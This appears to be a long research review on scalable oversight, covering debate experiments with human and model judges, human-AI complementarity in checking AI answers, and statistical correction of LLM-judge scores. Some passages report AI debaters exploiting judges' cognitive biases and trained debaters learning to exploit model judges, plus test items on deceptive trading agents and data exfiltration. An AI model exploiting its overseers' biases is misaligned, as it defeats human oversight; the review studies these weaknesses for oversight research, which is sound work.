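### Do people change their minds when they are wrong?

The largest recent experiment used human judges and no hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, on each of ten scientific and technological topics. For the topic of supersonic aircraft, participants first said whether they thought such aircraft existed, then chose between two accounts of American policy in the 1970s. In the true account, the United States banned supersonic passenger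 flights and so constrained an existing market. In the false one, it funded exploratory research and gave up because the idea was not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to choose the false account.

Participants stated how confident they were, then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters could not show verified quotations. After the debate, participants chose again. In a separate condition, they answered a different question on the same topic, to test whether a change of mind carried over. Others questioned a consultant instead.

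Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after exclusions. Roughly half the participants in each condition started with the false belief about the general topic. Some conditions also included a discussion, either among people or between one person and two language models. For two further comparisons, the researchers combined the verdicts of people who read the same debate without discussing it.

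| How the verdict was reached | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, same question | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The increase from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = .028, after correcting for the number of tests). The test considers only people who changed their answer. In the debate condition, 19 people switched from wrong to right and only 4 from right to wrong, which would be very unlikely if debates were equally likely to move people in either direction. In consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point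 scale, more than either debate condition did.

This is good evidence that debate corrected more mistakes than it caused, but weaker evidence that people judged well afterwards. Guessing between two options gives 50%, and 53 correct answers out of 92 is not clearly better than that. People who started with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44% correct, so they were still wrong more often than right. OpenAI's team had aimed for over 90%.

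Each group was small enough for chance differences to matter. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve. It finished nine points above the consultancy group, with a standard error of about eight, so the final scores alone don't show that debate beats consultancy. The difference in improvement favours debate more strongly, at 19 points with a standard error of about nine.

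The result on related questions is even less certain. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to these questions, because accuracy after the debate was almost the same as when people answered the debated question. But final accuracy, at 58.4%, was not significantly above chance, and the interval for the difference between the two debate conditions runs from about −15 to +13 points. The data are therefore as consistent with a substantial loss of benefit as with no loss.

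The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. One general belief they labeled true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which a person could reasonably dispute. A few disputable items would not explain a 16-point improvement, but they make it harder to say what the highest achievable score is.

### The same debates before language models

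Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to models that they expected to be weaker than the debaters. Without any instruction about what to believe, the models scored as follows:

| Model judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
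| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 (p = .044) and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 is larger than GPT-5.2's rise but is not significant (p = .068).

These models already knew most of the answers. A judge that starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points, which is less than the people in the debate condition gained, so the comparison can't show that people are better at learning from debates. Limited room for improvement doesn't explain all the results, though. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at the same level, but one improved and the other got worse.

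To leave more room for improvement, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at about 51%. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. Among people who started with a false belief, accuracy had risen from 20% to 44%.

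That contrast is suggestive, but a person who is mistaken about supersonic aircraft differs from a model that can give the right answer but has been told to take a mistaken view. Carro and colleagues told the models to answer from the assigned point of view and also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some models may have kept their answers only because they were following the first instruction. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. Some weaker models did correct their judgments, and for those that didn't, it is unclear whether the debate was unconvincing or the models were poor imitations of a mistaken person.

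### Judges with strong beliefs

Few people have strong feelings about exascale computing, another of Carro and colleagues' topics, but many had firm opinions about COVID-19, the subject of an earlier experiment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The participants judged scientific claims before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single consultant. The debaters and the consultant could all cite sources.

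| Judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy, before → after | Debate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical views | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Everyone | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

Debate helped both sceptics and people with mainstream views by about seven points, so strong opinions did not stop people from learning from it. It was clearly better than consultancy only for people with mainstream views. For sceptics, the final difference between debate and consultancy was under five points and not significant (p = .2).

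Debate's advantage over consultancy in the mainstream group came mostly from consultants misleading judges. When these judges began with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time. This result is a warning about persuasive AI advisers in general. It also shows how debate can far outperform consultancy while only modestly improving on what judges believed beforehand.

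Each person judged several claims in each condition, so the 896 sessions give a better estimate of the average effect than of differences between kinds of people. Those comparisons had only 34 people in each group. The gain was smaller than in Carro and colleagues' study, but participants in that study had started much lower.

An opposing debater doesn't protect judges from every kind of manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who was guilty in detective stories, with one side using a rhetorical device such as unnecessary jargon or extra length. Human judges' verdicts shifted towards that side on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study could not establish the effect of any single device.

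The researchers kept the opponent's speeches the same with and without the device, so the opponent never pointed it out, though a debater trained to win might have. People who could say which side was using a device were less likely to vote for that side, which suggests that pointing it out might help. But they identified that side only after voting, and people may be quicker to notice a device on the side they have already rejected.

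### When a jury helps

Carro and colleagues discuss *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and that diverse juries might reduce this danger.

Whether a jury helps depends on how its members' errors are related. In both of the following cases, an individual juror is right 58% of the time, about as often as Carro and colleagues' participants after a debate:

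| Pattern of errors | One juror | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% chance of being right on every question | 58% | 62% | 95% |
| 80% chance on half the questions, 36% on the rest | 58% | 60% | 50% |

Pooling jurors, like pooling raters, cancels out independent errors (the first row) but not shared ones (the second row). When half of the questions mislead most people, a large jury gets nearly all of those questions wrong and does worse overall than a single juror. Debaters in training would also learn which arguments mislead most jurors and use them more often.

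In Carro and colleagues' study, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, close to the rate expected if members' errors were independent. Accuracy depended heavily on what the group believed at the start. Groups in which most members held the true general belief were right 83% of the time, while groups in which most held the false one were right only 42% of the time, no better than individuals who held the false belief.

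Weighting votes by confidence raised the overall figure from 62.5% to 65.3%, or two more correct groups out of 72, which is too small a difference to recommend one rule over the other. Weighting may still help, because people who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Among verdicts with at least 75% confidence, 74% were correct, compared with 61% of all verdicts in the same pool. But when Wen and colleagues trained a model on human approval, readers approved more wrong answers with complete confidence. Debaters trained against a confidence-weighted jury would have an incentive to produce the same unwarranted certainty.

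The researchers formed the voting groups after the experiment from people who had never met. When people did discuss the case after the debate, accuracy stayed at about 62–63%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Adding two language models to the discussion did not help significantly either.

All-model panels give a clearer example of shared error. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, mainly because panels with a correct majority switched to a wrong answer during discussion. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58% to 64%. These judges differed in both model and assigned demographic persona, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety mattered. Going from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve final accuracy under any voting or discussion rule.

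No comparable experiment has varied the diversity of human juries in debate. Such an experiment would collect separate verdicts from several people on the same debates and check how often they make the same mistakes. A model could suggest which people to put together on a jury, but the experiment would still have to measure the mistakes they share.

### Can model judges stand in for human ones?

The experiments so far don't support any fixed adjustment for estimating how well people judge debates from tests on models. Researchers could use one if models were consistently a little better or a little worse than people at judging.

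| Correct after debate | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% | 70%, or 79% with human-like personas |
| Carro and colleagues | 58% | 79% (Claude Sonnet 4), 90% (GPT-5.2) |

The difference depends on what each kind of judge knows beforehand. Khan and colleagues' human and model judges hadn't read the stories, so they all started near chance. The human judges, who had also been trained, made better use of the debate. Carro and colleagues' models had probably learned the relevant facts before the debate, so their higher final scores are weak evidence of how much they learned from it.

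Rahman and colleagues take the high accuracy of their persona-based judges as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced models. They may be right, but that accuracy counts against using the judges to predict people. If a simulated sceptic is right more often than real sceptics, it doesn't simulate them well, even if it is a useful judge.

Model judges are still useful for finding problems cheaply. Kenton and colleagues tested nine kinds of task with about five million model calls. They found that debate helps little without a text hidden from the judge, which gave later researchers a specific claim to check on people. Liu and colleagues kept only the versions of their rhetorical devices that changed at least one model's verdict, and those versions also influenced people. A weakness found in models is therefore worth testing on human judges, but finding none in models gives much less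 reassurance, because people may have weaknesses that models lack.

This matters most once debaters learn from their judges. According to Carro and colleagues, training debaters against a model judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems in recent experiments, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. None of the human experiments described here used AI debaters trained on human verdicts. Khan and colleagues selected arguments that persuaded a language model, and Carro and colleagues instructed an existing model to debate. Their results show how people respond to arguments that training has not adapted to human weaknesses. As with approval ratings, developers would have to keep measuring judges' errors as training changed the arguments.

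A developer who plans to use models as judges instead of people should test those models, because good results with human judges would not show that the models can judge debates well.

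## What happens when people check AI work with AI help?

In a debate, the judge hears from two advisers who disagree, but everyday checking usually involves one assistant, which offers an answer, some reasons or a few search results and leaves the decision to the person. If people and models make different mistakes, the two together could be more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. Researchers have found complementarity on some tasks, but they have also found that an assistant's help can lead people to repeat its mistakes.

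### Ten people and a chatbot

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studies how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. It uses sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed the year before, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. For example, people without medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. Doctors would judge only at the end whether the participants had succeeded.

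The experiment was simpler, in that participants could only chat with the model and answer keys replaced the experts. Five people answered 100 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many school and professional subjects. Another five answered 100 of the QuALITY story questions also used in the debate experiments, with a five-minute limit that kept them from reading the whole story. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had on their own.

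Bowman and colleagues excluded the best participant in each group. These two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, while the others averaged 57% and 49%. The exclusion fits the design, since sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model, but it leaves only four people per task.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) analyzed the transcripts to find out where the gains came from. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. One might expect the opposite if careful questioning had exposed the model's errors. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern, though the story questions did not. People may talk longer about harder questions, so this doesn't show that questioning the model hurts, but it does suggest that many participants gave their own answer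 when they knew it and copied the model when they didn't.

That strategy can produce large gains. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions, and the model is right 65% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person guesses on the other 70, they score about 48. If they copy the model's answers instead, they score 30 + 0.65 × 70 = 75.5, about 10 points above the model and 28 above their own score. They never have to find a flaw in anything the model wrote. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy beats the model by only 1.5 points, and someone who knows none of the answers gains nothing over the model.

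### Growing confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to answer correctly without help. Each question had two options, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In Study 1, 192 people answered four questions each and could question GPT-3.5 freely. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen each person's questions so that the model was right on exactly three of the four.

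Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but copying the model's direct answers every time would have given 75%. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong when asked directly. Judging from their overall score, they also missed about 100 of the 576 that it had got right, so they lost more correct answers than they gained by departing from the model's answers.

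In 40 of the 72 corrections, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its responses, or did both. In another 20, the model changed its answer during the conversation. Neither route to a correction would work with a model that was consistently wrong or deliberately hid its errors.

Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This group did better than the others when the model was wrong, but its overall accuracy (73% against 69%) did not improve significantly more than theirs.

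Two well-known biases could explain why people defer to a model even when they know it makes mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs.

Study 2 gave people a much better chance to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They were paid $17.50 a question and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They saw a written answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and stated their confidence before and after reading it, and again after their research. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its own answer. The list made no significant difference. People who had it were right 73% of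 the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened to participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a person who verifies a few of them may come to trust the conclusion. Alternatively, the websites themselves may have been misleading. The randomised experiment can't rule this out, because everyone in it had seen GPT-4's answer before starting the research.

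A separate group of ten people did the research without any AI answer and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 other participants, and two scored lower than almost everyone. This is weak evidence because the group was small and wasn't part of the randomised experiment, but it is the pattern one would expect if seeing GPT-4's answer pulled both good and bad researchers towards 75%.

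*Confirmation Bias* (2026), the conference version of the paper, stresses that these results apply only to simple help and don't count against more elaborate methods such as debates with several turns. It also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

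### Evidence without a verdict

This suggests giving people the cases where they are likely to do better than the model and leaving the rest to the model. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tried this in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People and an AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the majority verdict of several people was correct for 80.6%.

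The researchers sampled the AI's verdict 50 times and used the share of samples that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On 280 sentences this share was 62% or lower. The AI's accuracy on these was only 60.5%, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict for these sentences and the AI's for the others raised overall accuracy by

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

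to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which probably flatters the result a little, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

They then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences, each on a different group of raters. Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other kind of help produced a significant overall improvement. Raters who saw the evidence along with the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence did better than unaided raters when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%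 against 61.5%).

When Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with evidence-only help and again took the majority verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Part of this gain may have come from practice, because the unassisted ratings used for comparison came from an earlier round and people could take part in more than one. By the last round, the accuracy of unaided individuals had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Evidence-only help then made no significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. The researchers therefore call complementarity a moving target.

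### Opportunity and risk

In fact-checking, a good quotation can often show whether a claim is true. Shi and colleagues looked for complementarity in a wider range of tasks, from instructions for a household robot to possible deception by an AI system. They reviewed more than forty benchmarks and kept those with reliable answers on which a screening model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a benchmark because models already did too well on it, so the accuracy figures are for unusually hard questions.

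Three people judged each of the 3,957 questions under each of three conditions, one without help and two with different kinds of AI help. In each condition, the most common answer among the three counted as the committee's answer.

To measure how much people could add to a model, Shi and colleagues define two quantities:

Ω = P(human right, model wrong)

R = P(human wrong, model right)

They call Ω the opportunity, because these are the questions on which switching to the human answer would correct an error. R is the risk, because switching would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. For unassisted committees and Anthropic's Sonnet, Ω was 12.7% and R was 15.5%:

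| Share of all questions | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% (Ω) | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% (R) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Replacing all of Sonnet's answers with the committee's would gain 12.7 points and lose 15.5, so accuracy would fall from 65.3% to 62.5%. A router is a rule for choosing whose answer to use on each question. A perfect router would switch to the committee only where that corrects an error, and would reach 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. Both were wrong on the remaining 22.0%, so no router could do better.

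No one could have inferred this from the two accuracies alone. If the committee's errors had been independent of Sonnet's, the committee would have been right on 62.5% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, and Ω would have been 0.347 × 0.625 ≈ 21.7%. If the committee had also got all of those questions wrong, Ω would have been zero and consulting people would have been pointless.

The correlation between errors is 0 when they are independent and 1 when two judges fail on exactly the same questions. It was 0.41 between people and models but 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Committees were less accurate overall than Gemini, yet they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. A second model is therefore a poor substitute for a person here, even if it is the better judge. (The same overlap limits what panels of LLM judges can achieve.)

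People were particularly useful for refusing dangerous household tasks. On one group of clearly specified tasks, committees correctly refused 48 that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the committees accepted. But the committees also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted, so part of their advantage came from greater caution. In a test about insider trading, people instead corrected false alarms. Sonnet wrongly labelled as deceptive 31 honest reports that the committees judged correctly, and the committees made the opposite mistake only twice.

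### How help changed people's mistakes

One kind of help showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Shi and colleagues put the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence in them, to discourage raters from picking its top answer. In the other kind, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table compares each assisted committee with an unassisted one. The figures for the assisted perfect routers follow from the reported accuracies.

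| Committee | Accuracy overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | With a perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 78.0% |
| With Sonnet's help | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 72.4% |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| With Gemini's help | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 71.4% |

Gemini's help made committees two points more accurate, mainly because they agreed with Gemini more often. But they corrected far fewer of its errors, and the highest accuracy any router could achieve fell by about five points. Human answers that repeat Gemini's add little for a developer who already has Gemini's answers.

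The effect of AI help also varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. Sonnet's help lowered accuracy by 26 points on questions that called for web searches, probably in part because the assistant had no search engine.

Offering several answers did little to make people more critical. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time on questions about which reply a user had preferred. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but it filled in 96% of the answers on questions about cultural knowledge.

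One of the insider-trading questions shows how AI suggestions swayed raters. An AI trading agent bought shares after a tip and mentioned the tip in its report to its manager. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet's suggestions included both answers, and its rationale for "deceptive" was that the agent had tried to obscure the real reason for the trade. All three assisted raters chose "deceptive", although they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

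AI help can also lead raters into errors that the model did not make. In one question, raters had to identify a Danish film director from the gaps between his birth year and those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters saw only the intermediate questions, with some answers filled in. Each of the three raters started from a different filled-in answer and arrived at a different wrong director.

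Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters are observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Only 11 people supplied all the unassisted judgments on the household tasks, while 43 worked with Gemini's help. But weaker raters would probably do worse on every kind of question, whereas the assisted raters did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if they were following it. Jain and colleagues, who split a single pool of raters into groups, found the same pattern when they showed raters the AI's reasoning and verdict.

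A few apparent cases of over-reliance were probably errors in the answer key. For one transcript, assisted raters accepted the model's verdict that an agent was behaving suspiciously, which was wrong according to the key. Shi and colleagues read the transcript and found that the agent had sent out data it shouldn't have.

### Why routers gained so little

Even with unassisted judgments, improving on Sonnet by combining its answers with people's requires knowing when to trust the person. Exactly one of Sonnet and the unassisted committee was right on 12.7 + 15.5 = 28.2% of the questions. Always siding with Sonnet gets 55% of these right. Both were right on another 49.8%, so a router that picked the correct side in 65% of the disagreements would reach 49.8 + 0.65 × 28.2 ≈ 68.1% overall. That is less than three points above Sonnet alone, so a router has to choose very accurately to improve the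 results much.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations, varying the dataset, the model, the kind of help, and how they measured and adjusted confidence. Even when they used whichever routing rule did best on the test questions, the average result was 0.3 points worse than relying on the better of the two sources. Some configurations did help. One took the answer from Sonnet or the unassisted committee, whichever was more confident, and raised accuracy on the test questions from 67.0% to 67.9%, though a perfect router would have reached 79.1%. On questions that called for web searches, the best rule gained about five points, which fits the earlier success in fact-checking.

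Shi and colleagues compared three methods for routing questions to a person or an AI. The methods did worst on the safety and deception datasets, where about 59% of the useful human corrections were missed by all three, compared with 3–4% on the other datasets. One reason is that models can be consistently wrong. On 39 dangerous household tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule based on its consistency kept that answer. Asking a language model to read each question and decide who should answer it did no better, because the researchers had based its instructions on patterns from an earlier study that did not hold in this one.

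Routing worked in *Human-AI Complementarity* because the AI's confidence was low on many of the sentences where people were more accurate. Developers can't assume this will hold for another task. To find out, they need model answers and independent human answers to the same questions.

### Recording judgments before and after help

A developer who collected only judgments made with Gemini's help would get slightly more accurate labels but lose about two-fifths of the corrections that unassisted committees supplied. No later analysis could recover them, because when an assisted rater chooses "deceptive", the record doesn't show whether the rater would have chosen it without seeing the model's suggestion. Unassisted judgments alone don't show how people will perform in a workplace where they have an AI assistant, so researchers should record both kinds.

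The simplest way to measure the effect of help is to ask each person for an answer and a confidence rating, then show them the help and ask again. Recchia and colleagues recorded people's views before and after help in both of their experiments. Comparing the same person's judgments avoids the risk that two groups differed from the start. Shi and colleagues also suggest, based on earlier research, asking for a judgment first to reduce over-reliance. But if committing to an answer makes people more critical, the second answer will not show how they behave when they see the AI's suggestion immediately. Some participants should therefore get the help from the beginning.

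Small differences in how researchers collect assisted and unassisted answers can create or hide an effect. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues initially had about seven unassisted answers per question but only three assisted ones, because older data had ended up in the unassisted group. Larger committees vote more accurately, so help appeared to reduce accuracy when it actually improved it. On another dataset, their software discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because raters had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none of the answers given with Gemini's help, because the interface controlled their format. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of that help.

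Researchers also have to make sure that unassisted judgments are unassisted. The instructions for the household tasks prohibited outside help, but Shi and colleagues don't know how many raters used the internet on the other datasets, where some could have consulted a chatbot. They have not released the ratings, to keep the raters anonymous, and acknowledge that the study had no explicit consent procedure. Asking participants in advance for permission to share anonymised answers would make it easier for others to test new routers on such data.

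Collecting judgments both with and without AI help is expensive and not always necessary. If the only aim is to label training examples correctly, and tests show that help makes people much more accurate on the task, assisted judgments may be enough. The possible gain from unassisted judgments also shrinks as models improve, because Ω can't exceed the model's error rate. If a model is right 98% of the time, even a perfect router could add at most two percentage points of accuracy, though those points could matter a lot if the errors are dangerous.

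Researchers can reuse unassisted judgments when a new model comes out. They can run the model on the same questions and calculate Ω and R without recruiting anyone. Assisted judgments are harder to reuse because they partly reflect an older model's advice.

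## How many human labels are needed when AI labels are cheap?

Developers often want a single number about a model, such as the share of its answers that careful readers would accept. An LLM judge can estimate that number, but the estimate may be wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of 1,000 judgments at about $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6 and about 4 cents for JEV, a commercial service that returns verdicts without explanations. Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers $17.50 per question, and at that rate 1,000 human judgments would cost $17,500. It therefore makes sense to buy many AI labels and use a few human labels to correct them.

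### Correcting the judge's average

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general method for combining AI and human labels. The AI judge labels everything, and people label a random sample. Researchers then compare the two sets of labels on the sample to estimate how far off the judge's average is, and adjust the average for the whole set by that amount.

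Suppose a model has produced 10,000 outputs and the judge passes 72% of them. Researchers pick 200 at random and have people label those too:

| Sampled outputs | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 118 | 24 | 142 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 52 | 58 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

On the sample, the judge passed 71% and people passed 62%, so the judge's pass rate was 9 points too high. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 72 − 9 = 63%.

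The researchers could have ignored the judge and reported 62%. But 200 outputs may by chance be a little better or worse than the rest, and the judge's labels help correct for that. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 3.4 points for the human labels alone. For the corrected estimate, it depends mainly on the differences between human and judge labels. These are −1 for 24 outputs, +1 for 6 and 0 for the other 170, so their variance is 30/200 − 0.09² ≈ 0.142. The judge's average over 10,000 outputs adds very little:

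standard error = √(0.142 / 200 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 10,000) ≈ 2.7 points

Reaching this precision with human labels alone would take about 323 labels. At the freelancers' rate, the extra 123 labels would have cost about $2,150, while 10,000 judgments by GPT-6 cost about $120.

The method does not assume that the judge is any good. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. However, as *PPI++* (2023) points out, a sufficiently poor judge makes the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. The remedy is to give the judge a weight λ:

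estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on everything − judge's average on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight is roughly the covariance between human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. Here it is about 0.71, which gives an estimate of 62.7% with a standard error of 2.5 points. Combined with the judge's labels, the 200 human labels give about the same precision as 366 human labels alone.

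### How much a good judge saves

With unlimited AI labels and the best weight, each human label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels:

| ρ | Value of each human label | Human labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 510 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 360 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 190 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 98 |

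In the worked example, ρ is 0.68, so even with unlimited AI labels, the 200 human labels would be worth only 372 human labels. With 10,000 AI labels, they are already worth 366. A better AI judge would help much more than additional labels from the same judge. *The RAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating systems that look up documents before answering, reports an extreme case. Its judge passed wrong answers so often that even a large number of its labels could not replace a modest number of human ones.

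*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns the formula into a rule for planning studies, in which the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about ρ². With human labels alone, researchers would need about 740 to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the true pass rate and a target, at the usual 5% significance level. If they also used the judge from the example and its 10,000 labels, they would need about 410 human labels.

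Disagreement among people limits these savings. No judge can predict the random part of a rater's answer. If raters are interchangeable, ρ² therefore can't exceed the correlation between two raters' labels, which is roughly their kappa. Kappa was a little under 0.4 for the physicians who graded HealthBench, so even with a perfect judge, each physician's label would be as informative as at most about 1.7 labels without one. Having several physicians grade each case would raise the limit, but that takes more labels.

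According to Chen and colleagues, when two versions of a model are compared on the same prompts, the saving in human labels depends on how well the difference between the judge's two scores correlates with the difference between the human ones. This correlation can be higher or lower than ρ for either version alone. A judge that easily tells good answers from bad ones may save few labels when both versions mostly give good answers.

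### High agreement does not make the correction optional

Researchers often report that their judge agrees well with people and then run statistical tests on its raw scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to show that these tests can give far too many false alarms. When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level should report one only 5% of the time. In one case the test did so about 37% of the time, even though kappa between the judge and people was 0.81, which by a common convention counts as almost perfect agreement. For scores on a scale, the risk was highest when agreement was high. This is plausibly because a small bias is more likely to produce a statistically significant difference when the judge is consistent than when it is noisy.

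The bias can also hide a real effect. In an example with simulated data, a new prompt made a model's writing plainer and raised its true score by 1.5 points out of 25. It also made the answers shorter, and the judge favoured long answers. The judge's scores showed no real difference between the prompts, even though its agreement with human scores was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Arawjo therefore recommends always correcting the scores and using ρ² only to decide whether to use the judge. In the simulations, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 made the human labels as useful as about 1.5 times as many labels analysed alone. Below 0.2, the gain was too small to justify using the judge, and researchers would do as well to analyse only the human labels.

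### Judging a model that is better than the judge

Developers most need to evaluate their newest models, which may be better than any model available to judge them. A judge's uncorrected scores can then rank models in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks the extra right answers as wrong because they differ from its own, and it marks the errors it shares with each model as right. It therefore gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 90, when the true scores are 85 and 90.

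Human labels can fix the order, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. More exactly, let b be the model's true score and a the share of outputs on which the judge's verdict is correct. If 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5, and so 1/(1 − ρ²) ≤ 2.

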